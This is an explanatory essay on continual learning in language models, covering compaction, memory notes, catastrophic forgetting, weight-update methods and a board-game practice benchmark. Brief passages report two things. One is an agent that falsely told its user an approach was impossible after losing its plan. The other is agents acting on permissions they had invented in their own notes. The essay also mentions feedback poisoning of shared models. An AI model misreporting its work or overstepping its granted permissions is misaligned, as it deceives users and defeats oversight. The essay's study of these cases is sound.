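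After compaction, Claude Code often undid Patel's optimizations because it had lost the reason for them. Optimized code often looks odd, so anyone who doesn't know the reason for it might reasonably tidy it up. thezvi had run into the same problem and thought it had obvious fixes. For instance, explaining the reason in a comment beside the code would help, because compaction can't remove it there, but someone has to realize in advance that the reason will matter.

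Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, turned a similar accident into an experiment. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had to stop unwanted line breaks from appearing when a user copied text out of a terminal program. It found that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. Then the harness compacted the session, before the agent had written any of the code. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and told the user that the first approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and counted how often the agent kept to its plan:

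| What the agent had to work from | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A digest that a program made, mostly from the latest messages | 12 of 35 |
| Every message from the user and the agent, word for word, with a tool for searching the rest | 24 of 35 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, the private text that a model writes before it acts, and the harness did not show that text to the summarizer. The search tool could reach the reasoning, so Woolford and Suzuki blocked this access in 70 more runs. The agent still kept the plan in 40 of them, evidently because its messages and actions after the decision were enough for it to work out what it had been doing. The difference was even larger with GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, which kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with the word-for-word record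 and in none of 20 with a summary. It lost the plan in the summary runs because every summary described the session as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function.

Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, and the method that did best was their own, so we can't tell from the figures how often summaries derail ordinary work. The comparison with the full history is still convincing, because the agent always kept the plan when it could see everything. They also cite research in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build. If a client's main instruction is a prohibition, a summary is therefore more likely to omit it.

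### Stores, notes and playbooks

With retrieval, the harness keeps past text outside the window and brings back the parts that seem relevant. *REMORY* (2026) describes an earlier system, MemGPT, as dividing memory into a working part and an archive. Such a store can also hold summaries, extracted facts and structured notes, according to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026). A search happens after the question is known, whereas a summary is written beforehand. But Woolford and Suzuki observe that an agent has little reason to look for something it doesn't know it has lost. For example, a model about to tidy up odd-looking code may never search for the reason it was written that way.

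Notes are shorter and easier to check. According to *LOCA-bench* (2026), Anthropic's memory tool lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist from one conversation to the next. But a note records the model's interpretation of what happened, which may be wrong. Woolford and Suzuki mention work in which agents wrote summaries for their own later use that included permissions nobody had given, and some of the agents then acted on those permissions.

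A skill file holds a procedure, such as how to lay out a client's newsletter and run the spelling check. Typically the harness first shows the model only the file's name and a short description, and the model opens the file when a task seems to match. This saves space in the context window, but a procedure written for an ordinary newsletter may not cover how to handle an obituary.

Playbooks are meant to collect lessons more systematically. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model in three roles. The "Generator" attempts a task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The "Reflector" studies the attempt and draws lessons from what went right and wrong. The "Curator" turns those lessons into short entries. A program that uses no language model then adds the entries to the playbook, counts how often each has been helpful or harmful,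 and removes duplicates.

The program does the merging because models had done it badly. Zhang and colleagues observed this with an earlier method, in which the model rewrote its whole file after each task. After 60 steps the file was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no file. They call this context collapse. Small edits prevent it, and with them the playbook raised scores on tasks in simulated phone and office apps by about ten points on average. The playbook is still limited to the lessons that the Reflector draws. If the Reflector misidentifies the cause of a failure, it may add confidently worded bad advice, which stays in the playbook until the counts show that it is unhelpful.

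### What products save

Commercial products combine several of these methods. Claude's chat memory is a separate database that the model can consult much like an attached file, according to Transformer. Woolford and Suzuki report that after compaction, Claude Code gives the model the location of the full transcript and indicates that the latest messages are word for word and that the summary may be out of date. If the summary omits Patel's reason for an optimization, the model can now find it in the transcript, but only if it looks there.

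Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, also has built-in procedures for memory and skills, according to *Continual Learning Exam*. These features can give a model the judgement an editor would gain from six months of newsletters only if a person or the model can write that judgement down in a file.

### Whether text can carry tacit skill

Patel doubts that it can, at least outside software engineering, where most of the work is already text. An editor may know that a sentence drags but be unable to explain how she knows. She can't put that knowledge in a note, so a model that reads her notes will get only what she could explain.

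But people are poor at using written instructions, and models may be much better. Polanyi's cyclist falls off because she can't apply the rule in time. A copywriter given forty pages of house style will remember perhaps a dozen rules while she writes, whereas a model has all forty pages in its context window for every sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that people often do best with a concise general rule, but that language models do better with long, detailed text from which they can pick out what is relevant. Their tests used apps, financial documents and similar material, where somebody could have stated most of the lessons, so we can learn little about taste from them.

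Patel's experience of writing essays with a model is better evidence on taste, and it partly undermines his objection. When he replaced a bad paragraph with his own, the model's next suggestions improved. He had not explained his style, but his paragraph showed it, just as the client's three headlines showed an unstated rule. Because the weights were fixed, everything the model gained in that session came from the text in its context window. Nobody kept that text, so the gains were gone the next day. If a harness had saved it and put it back the next morning, the model would have been exactly where it was when he stopped. thezvi therefore suggested giving the model a set of well-chosen examples at the start.

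A context window can hold many corrections. If the client corrects ten paragraphs in each of fifty newsletters a year, and each paragraph with its correction takes 300 tokens, a year of corrections takes 150,000 tokens. A million-token window would hold more than six years of them. But models use a full window less well than a nearly empty one, and the agency would pay for the model to read all the corrections in every session.

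An editor's written corrections leave out some of what she learned from, such as the client's hesitation on the telephone or the openings she tried in her head and rejected. The model must also find the pattern in the corrections, which may be hard if the client's taste is unlike anything in its training. A saxophonist's skill cannot be taught this way at all, because it has to be learned through physical practice. But when the work is producing text, an editor's inability to put what she knows into words does not mean that no text could convey it. One could test this by giving a model a year of an editor's corrections and asking the client to compare its drafts with hers without knowing which were which.

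### Notes and the four tests of learning

A saved file can last for years, but its contents can become less useful. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the small model Qwen3-8B kept a playbook while it worked through tool use, then financial questions, then biology. Its accuracy on the financial questions rose, then fell after it moved on to biology. The weights had not changed, so the playbook caused the drop. This kind of forgetting is easier to fix than forgetting caused by damage to the weights, because the harness could have saved a copy of the financial playbook and reloaded it.

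Lessons in text carry over to new cases that have something in common with the old ones. The headline rule, for example, applies to headlines that the client has never seen. In the same experiments, a playbook helped Qwen3-8B with sequences of related tasks in web applications, where each step built on the last, although the model still failed more often as the sequences got longer. What a model learned about financial questions did not help it in biology, but few accountants could use their knowledge of finance there either.

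The main strength of learning from text is that it takes little experience. A model can learn a rule about headlines from three corrections, and one remark was enough to teach it to use short sentences. People rarely learn faster than that, and reinforcement learning needs far more attempts. It is less clear how many examples a model needs to learn a taste that no short rule describes, or whether it stops improving after the first few.

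The model usually chooses what goes in its notes, and the developer decides nearly everything else about how it learns. Zhang and colleagues' Reflector picks the lessons, but the researchers decided that it would reflect after each task and that the file would consist of short entries. An editor who found her notes unhelpful could throw them away and call the client instead. A model can do the same only if its harness lets it change how it takes notes and contact the client.

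## Changing a model's weights after release

Notes and saved corrections don't change a model's weights. A developer could instead keep training the model after release, using the copywriter's corrections and other data from its use. If the client's taste were in the weights, it could not be lost in a summary, and the model would not have to read about it every morning. But a network that learns something new this way tends to get worse at what it could already do.

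### The sums that a network forgot

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that have a one in them, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it knew them all. They then trained it on the 17 sums that have a two in them. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five rounds of training on the second. After ten rounds it was 1 per cent, and after 15 the network could not do any of the original sums. At first it got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

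People forget too, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They could still recall more than half of the old pairs after mastering the new ones. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost practically all the old pairs before it got any of the new ones right (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995, *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*).

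A program with three weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it recommends a sentence length by adding up the weights that apply: n for any newsletter, a for client A and b for client B. All three start at 0. Client A wants 10 words. Training spreads the correction evenly over the weights in use, so n and a both become 5. Client B wants 30 words, and the program recommends n + b = 5, which is 25 too few. Training on client B alone therefore raises n and b by 12.5 each. The recommendation for client A changes as well:

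before: n + a = 5 + 5 = 10

after: n + a = 17.5 + 5 = 22.5

Client A now gets sentences more than twice as long as it wants. The second round of training did not concern client A, but it changed n, which both clients share.

Replacing n with a separate weight for each client would prevent this. But without n, the program would have no starting point for a third client and would recommend sentences of zero words. French makes the same point about networks in general, that sharing weights lets them apply what they have learned to new cases but also makes them forget. He and others reduced forgetting by making the patterns inside a network overlap less, but the networks then generalized less well.

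Two findings from that period made the problem look milder. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, so part of the knowledge must have survived, though later work found exceptions. And when researchers first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular subject, later learning did no catastrophic damage. Language models are still vulnerable to such damage, even though language is highly regular and they start with an enormous sample of it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, concluded that deep networks almost completely lack people's ability to add skills without losing old ones.

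### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain avoids the problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new event quickly. It then replays the memory many times, and each time the connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, change a little. After months or years, the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus.

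A surgeon had removed much of H.M.'s hippocampus. Afterward H.M. could not store new events, and he had also lost much of his memory of the weeks and months before the operation, though older memories seemed intact. Experiments on animals fit this pattern. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats that had the operation later did much better. Fading alone doesn't explain this result, because it should have made the older memories worse.

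To show why the neocortex has to learn slowly, McClelland and colleagues used a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that robins can fly. They then taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly, but it began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the rest of the lessons, it learned more slowly but hardly disturbed what it had already learned. Mixing also fixes the three-weight program. If training alternates between the two clients, the weights settle at about n = 13.3, a = −3.3 and b = 16.7, and both clients get what they want.

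Slow learning has another advantage, which a simple update rule brings out:

new weight = old weight + ε × (latest experience − old weight)

If ε is 1, the weight reflects only the latest experience. If it is 0.1, the weight is an average that depends mostly on the last ten or twenty experiences. A client who once asks for a long sentence in an obituary hasn't changed her mind about newsletters, and a small ε keeps that one request from changing the weight much.

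Not all researchers accept the theory, and its simulations used tiny networks, but it describes a gap in current products fairly well. A language model with notes has a fast store, the notes, which can take in a client's rule in an afternoon, and a slow store, the weights, which hold what it learned in training. It usually lacks a process for transferring what is in the notes to the weights.

### Losing the ability to learn

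Training can also make a network worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks, one after another. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 examples to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On the early tasks it got up to 88 per cent right. By the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear network, which can draw only simple distinctions, and sometimes worse. The tasks had not become harder. Forgetting cannot explain the decline either, because each test covered only the pair that the network had just studied.

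In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then dropped sharply. After 20 million steps the ant failed every time, even though its environment had not changed. Many of the network's units, the small components that pass signals along, had stopped responding. In the image networks, the units that still responded had become more alike.

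The researchers, who include Richard Sutton, kept the networks able to learn by replacing a few units during training. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit contributes:

usefulness = 0.99 × previous usefulness + 0.01 × size of output × total size of outgoing weights

From time to time, the method picks the least useful unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the change does not disturb the network's answers. It then exempts the new unit from replacement for a while, since the unit would otherwise look useless and be replaced again. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. A simpler remedy, a penalty on large weights, also worked well on the pictures.

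Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. They found that the decline is often severe after many tasks but may not appear after a few. A company that replaces its model every few months might never encounter it.

In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in an update, and have the network learn these step sizes from experience. He would also use continual backpropagation to supply fresh units. In the three-weight program, n would have a tiny step size and b a large one, so b would absorb nearly all of client B's correction and client A's results would change little. But this would work only if the program had learned a tiny step size for n, which other clients depend on, before client B's correction. His co-founder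 Khurram Javed therefore thinks developers cannot add the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

The claim that the problem is "curable" is a forecast that goes well beyond the published results. The 2024 experiments show that fresh units preserve a network's ability to learn, which Dohare and colleagues explicitly distinguish from remembering what it learned earlier. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts into a much better system within a couple of years, but he and Javed have not yet done so with a large language model.

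### Replay and small added sets of weights

The oldest remedy, replay, is the one that worked for the penguins. The developer mixes old material into the new training:

θ ← θ − η × (slope of the error on new examples + λ × slope of the error on old ones)

As before, θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. λ sets how much the old material counts. Replay is effective, as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) accept in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, but the more a model has learned, the more old material it has to replay. A modern model has also been through several kinds of training, so the developer would have to replay examples of how to behave as well as facts. The extreme form of replay is to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues call this the most common way to take in a lot of new data.

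Another option is to leave the original weights alone and train a small set beside them. In the usual method, called LoRA, a large table of weights W stays fixed, and the model uses

W + B·A

where B and A are two thin tables. If W is 2,048 by 8,192, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 32, B and A together have about 328,000, or 2 per cent as many. Training changes only those.

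LoRA only partly protects a model, because the added weights affect every answer. Removing them restores the original model exactly, but the new knowledge is lost. An agency could keep a separate set of added weights for each client and load whichever it needed, but nothing learned from one client would then help with another. Lin and colleagues also point out that a small set of weights can store only a limited amount, and cite research in which LoRA forgot less than full training but also learned less.

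### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues wanted a model with a great deal of room that would change only a little of it at a time. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of a million memory slots. For each token the model looks up a few dozen slots in each of four parallel searches and combines their contents. When it has to learn something, the training software ranks the slots by

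score = share of this batch's lookups × log( / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

and changes only those with the highest scores. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that distinguish a document. Take a slot that gets 5 per cent of the lookups for a new fact and appears in 9 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Its score is 0.05 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.23. A slot with twice the lookups that appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because it probably does general work, such as grammar. It is the equivalent of n, and the software leaves it alone.

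The researchers taught models 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one at a time, with 64 paraphrases of each. Then they gave them questions from a different collection and compared the scores with those from before the training:

| What the training changed | Fall in the score on other questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A small added set (LoRA) | 71% |
| The 500 highest-scoring memory slots | 11% |

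The model with memory slots learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. Lin and colleagues trained it with a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), which accounts for part of the difference in forgetting. When all three models used the same optimizer, the one with memory slots still forgot less.

The method works only on models with such a layer, which most lack. But *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added memory slots to a finished model with half a billion weights, using consumer hardware, and the model learned new facts with little forgetting. Both experiments tested facts, and an editor's judgement may not be something that can be stored in a few slots that ordinary text rarely uses, since judging a sentence draws on most of what she knows about language.

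### A model as its own teacher

A language model often does better with an example in its context window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to move that improvement into the weights:

1. The model answers a request without an example.
2. A second copy gets the same request along with an expert's answer, and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token that the first copy wrote.
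3. The training software adjusts the first copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to those of the second.

In symbols, training reduces

L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

Here x is the request, c is the expert's answer, and π gives the model's probabilities with or without that answer. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the two sides swapped. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that this steadies the process, because the first copy's target changes more slowly than the first copy does.

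The usual alternative is to train the model to reproduce the expert's answers word for word. This shifts its phrasing toward the expert's and changes its weights more than the task requires. In self-distillation, the model instead trains on its own attempts, with guidance on each token.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model with seven billion weights three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and reasoning about medical cases. With ordinary training, each skill declined sharply once the model moved on to the next, but self-distillation let the model keep the earlier skills while it learned the later ones.

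They also taught it about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. Some test questions were indirect. For example, a model that has learned about an earthquake in Myanmar should be able to use that knowledge when someone asks which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
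| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No new training, with the right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

The result for indirect questions suggests that the model could use the facts and had not just memorized replies. But the last row shows that giving the model the right article worked slightly better, so knowledge doesn't have to be in the weights for a model to use it. In that test someone had already found the article, which is often the hard part in real work.

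The method depends on how well a model learns from its context window, so it works better with larger models. On the chemistry questions, a model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary training, while one with seven billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. Self-distillation took about two and a half times the computation of ordinary training and four times as long, and it did not fully prevent forgetting. It also needs an expert's answer for every exercise. The researchers left learning from ordinary conversations with users to future work.

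*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces the expert's answer with feedback on the model's attempt, such as an error message. The second copy is given this feedback and then evaluates each token of the attempt. This partly answers Patel's complaint that a pass or fail carries so little information, since a remark such as "the opening sounds like a bank" could now affect particular words. The method needed fewer attempts to learn than a standard form of reinforcement learning, though it could do worse with weak models. The model may also learn nothing useful from misleading feedback.

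### Models that write their own exercises

In these methods a researcher decides what the model trains on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let the model decide. It reads a passage and writes its own training material, for instance a list of things that follow from the passage. They call this a self-edit. Ordinary training on the self-edit then changes the weights:

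θ′ ← training(θ, self-edit)

The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does well, the software trains the original model to write more self-edits of that kind. The inner training loop teaches the model the passage, and the outer loop teaches it to write more useful self-edits.

After this training, the model's self-edits raised its score on such questions from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent. They also worked better than study material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model of the time. In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to practise for visual puzzles from a menu of options, such as rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), compared with 20 per cent before it had learned how to choose. The test used eight puzzles, which the researchers had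 picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right practice. The best settings people had found by hand still did better.

Of the current methods, this is the closest to Patel's hypothetical model that invents its own exercises from a few words of feedback. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study on a model with eight billion weights, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collected new data. In both studies, though, the model could supply only training material and settings for an update procedure that people had fixed. During training, it also needed somebody to provide questions to test it, and a copywriter learning her client's taste has no set of questions with known answers.

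### Learning while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train a model on a document as it reads. The model predicts each token, and after every 1,000 or so the software uses the errors to update the weights:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average slope of the prediction error over the latest batch)

The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens, so anything it keeps from earlier text has to be stored in its weights. Only a quarter of its layers change, and each of those has an extra part that stays fixed to protect what the model had already learned. Earlier attempts worked poorly because they started from weights suited to a model that would not be updated. Tandon and colleagues instead ran the whole process during training and kept the starting weights that gave the best predictions after the updates.

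With three billion weights and documents of 128,000 tokens, Tandon and colleagues' model predicted text slightly better than one that could look back at the whole document, and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was far worse at exact recall, finding a pass key hidden in a text of that length 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the model with full access. The researchers compare this to a student who has forgotten the lecturer's first words but kept the ideas. Such a model would help a copywriter by absorbing a client's style, but it might get the client's telephone number wrong.

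However, the design resets the updated weights when a new document begins. The improvement does not persist, so in this respect the method is closer to compaction than to learning on the job. It does show that training can prepare a model for the updates it will get in use, which Javed also thinks is necessary.

### What the experiments leave open

These results make it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to learn after release. Small models have learned new facts and skills while keeping most of their old ones, and they could use what they learned about the 2025 disasters in new ways. Catastrophic forgetting is less of a barrier than it seemed in 1989.

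These experiments are much weaker evidence that a model could learn a job. The largest model in any of them had 14 billion weights, most of the tests used questions with known answers, and no model was taught more than three skills in sequence. None of the experiments had a model work for one client for six months and infer her wishes from her reactions. Self-distillation works better in larger models, which is encouraging, but it is still unknown whether it would let a model learn an editor's judgement from a few hundred newsletters.

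### Models that companies update from use

Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, already trains models on what its users do. Javed named two of its models, Composer and Tab, as examples of continual learning. Tab suggests code as a programmer types. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and then makes a single update from the whole batch. *Reflections on Richard Sutton's Interview* (2025), a personal blog post, called Cursor's work an early but promising sign. It also mentioned services that let businesses use reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model towards their own goals.

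A large batch reduces forgetting for the same reason that mixing did in the penguin example. When an update draws on many users, no single example can move the shared weights far. The method also suits code, because the user's next keystroke shows whether she accepted a suggestion, and because programmers want many of the same things.

Such a model learns what its users prefer on average. Javed complained that he would have to compete with 100,000 other people over what to teach it, when he wanted to teach his own copy something specific. In the newsletter example, a program that learned from both clients without telling them apart would settle on 20 words, which neither of them wants. Experience after release does change the weights of Cursor's models, so in that sense they learn on the job, but the model a programmer uses in her sixth month has learned very little from her in particular.

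### Why a developer might still freeze the weights

Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed, asked whether the real obstacle was the algorithm or practical matters such as infrastructure and privacy. Javed said it was absolutely the algorithm. He is probably right for a single user's stream of examples, but even a perfect algorithm would leave several other problems unsolved.

One obstacle is cost. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a thousand clients would need 28 terabytes. Giving each client only a small set of added weights, 1 per cent of the model's size, would reduce that to a manageable 280 gigabytes. Computing costs are harder to reduce, because a developer can run many customers' requests through one shared copy together, whereas a client's private copy would sit idle for most of the day. Each update also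 costs money, while saving a note costs almost nothing.

Privacy is a problem mainly when customers share the weights. If the model trains on a client's unannounced product, it might mention the product in a draft for a competitor. A client who leaves the agency can ask it to delete her file, but nobody can simply remove her data's effect on billions of weights. Training can also pass on more than the developer intended. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the second copy sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" because it had been given a text. The first copy began doing the same, although it had no text. The researchers suppressed this harmless habit by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer in training, but they called this a makeshift solution.

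The quality of the feedback is another problem. A copywriter who accepts a draft may like it or may just be in a hurry, and if she rewrites it she may not explain why. The methods that worked best in experiments learned from expert answers or automatic scores. Feedback can also be dishonest. Someone with enough accounts could praise bad suggestions until a shared model gave them to everyone. A saboteur could do less damage through a private copy, but one careless employee would have much more influence over it.

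Updating a model's weights after release would also make its safety tests out of date. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 still apply to the model that customers use because its weights are fixed. If Anthropic updated the weights, it would have to repeat the tests, some of which take people weeks, or trust that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in behaviour. McCloskey and Cohen's network is a reason not to assume that. Developers also use training to teach models what to refuse, and a model might forget this as easily as it forgets sums. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for forgetting with six standard benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code, but a model could do well on all of them after forgetting some of what it was taught to refuse.

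Sutton himself said that freezing a language model keeps its knowledge correct, because people check it after training and it doesn't change afterwards. He wants to build a mind that keeps itself in order while it changes, and calls this his company's biggest ambition. Until someone builds one, a developer who updates a model every day needs another way to know how it will behave after the next update.

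## Whether models get better at a game by playing it

Most models in use still have fixed weights, so they have to keep anything they learn from practice in notes and summaries. One way to find out how much they learn like this is to have them play an unfamiliar game many times and see whether their scores rise. People can play the same game for comparison. Games suit this test because nobody minds if a beginner loses ten times, whereas the copywriter's client would not accept ten bad newsletters.

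### An obscure card game

In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, published a test of this kind in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. The test uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and carries out missions. The researchers wanted a game at which models would start out weak but could in principle improve. Few people play *Earthborne Rangers*, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that is bad at reading pictures has no great disadvantage. It requires both long-term planning and careful play from turn to turn.

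The test covers only the first five in-game days of a campaign that can last 25. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. The player can complete up to 21 objectives in that time, a mixture of missions, rewards and notable events, but has to discover what they are.

A model gets the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, then plays the same five days, usually ten times. Epoch tells it in advance that only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The harness has to compact the history several times in every playthrough, so the model keeps a folder of notes to preserve specific lessons.

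### Flat scores in July

The first models Epoch tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were no better after 30 playthroughs than at the start. All three stayed far below 20, the score one experienced player had reached. Epoch still expected many newcomers to do worse than the models, guessing that a newcomer would complete between zero and eight objectives on a first attempt, probably nearer zero. Newer models outscored those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

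Models have made similar progress at another card game, Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reports that the leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. This large improvement is from one release to the next, so it does not show whether any one model gets better by playing.

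In Earthborne Rangers, the models struggled most with a rule about "fatigue". An attack removes cards from the top of the player's deck, rather than reducing the player's health as in many games. The day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who takes a lot of fatigue has fewer cards to use and less time to use them.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
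| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

A deck has 24 cards, and the figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

A round seems to use up one card even without fatigue, and the two models had about half as much playing time as the expert. An expert uses few resources to deal with dangerous creatures and obstacles before going after an objective. The models often went straight for the objective, took the fatigue, and left useful cards unplayed. Each model played roughly a thousand rounds over 30 playthroughs without learning to stop playing this way.

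The models also tried few of the decks available to them. Players build their deck before they start, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. The choice of four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles gives 32 basic kinds of deck. A sensible player with eight or more practice games would try many of them, but each model used one kind in at least half of its practice games, and some used nothing else. Even good notes can't show that another deck is better if the player has never used it. Newer models did not try more decks than older ones, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8.

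Epoch then gave the models a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. They completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch considered modest because the guide was close to an answer key. Ryle's stupid chess player likewise gained little from good advice. But Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to take, and scores rose more. The small gain was therefore partly due to the first guide. The models seem to have followed precise instructions better than they applied general advice, and in ordinary runs they had to write the instructions themselves.

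### The human study

The July report compared the models with a single expert, who recalled a recent playthrough. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a more careful study, which ran from 15 July to 15 August 2026. The researchers recruited 15 people, only some of whom already knew the game, through their personal and professional networks. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25 per cent for completing 10 objectives and another 25 per cent for completing 15.

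The participants played a text version of the game that ran on the same engine as the models' version, and received the same information as far as possible. They too had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. Because ten playthroughs take so long, they could stop early if they declared beforehand that their next two would count. Two people dropped out, and the best of the other 13 completed all 21 objectives. Epoch has since removed the detailed results from the benchmark's page and shows only the average and the best score, as lines on its charts.

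Epoch's "median human" is the median of 13 people who had some connection with the researchers and earned more if they played well. That is probably a higher standard than the median of the general public.

Epoch measures learning by comparing each player's final score, which is the better of the last two playthroughs, with an earlier score. It has to choose the earlier score differently for people and for models.

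model's learning score = final score in a long run − best score in a separate run of two playthroughs

person's learning score = final score − best score in her own first two playthroughs

For the separate run, Epoch restarts the model and tells it there will be no practice, so it should score as highly as it can at once. This is a version of gain. Epoch cannot reset a person, so it uses the first two playthroughs of her only run instead. She knew when she played them that they would not count. If she spent them experimenting, her early score would be too low and her learning score too high. Epoch read through the human games and found nobody who had played the early ones without trying to score well. It also thinks the game is hard enough for beginners to score badly even when they try.

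Another flaw in both versions is that they miss any improvement between the first and second playthroughs. Suppose a player completes 4 objectives in her first game, learns enough from it to complete 10 in her second, and then stays at 10. Her best early score equals her final score, so her learning score is zero. A player who completes 4 in each of the first two games and climbs to 10 more slowly gets a 6. A learning score of zero can therefore mean either very fast learning or none. For the July models we can rule out fast learning, because Epoch plotted every playthrough and the scores were flat from the beginning.

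### The autumn's models

Results changed quickly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Since then, Epoch AI has seen leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. According to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card.

The card lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. The best human participant had also discovered how much it could do, but earlier models had played it without realizing this. In September Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". The ban did not significantly affect several other leading models.

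This is a reasonable decision for a benchmark, though finding a trick is a good way to get better at a job, as when an accountant discovers a spreadsheet function that does a week's work. A perfect final score doesn't show whether Astra learned from practice, because that depends on how it found the trick. It learned from experience if it stumbled on the possibilities in its third game and wrote them down for the fourth, but not if it saw them when it first looked up the card.

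The learning scores, which are more informative, were negative or indistinguishable from zero in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained between two and three. Five objectives is at least 24 per cent of the possible improvement, since no player has more than 21 left to complete.

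More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This seems slightly inconsistent with the October figure for Opus 5.5. Perhaps Ou does not count that figure because it came from only one setting.

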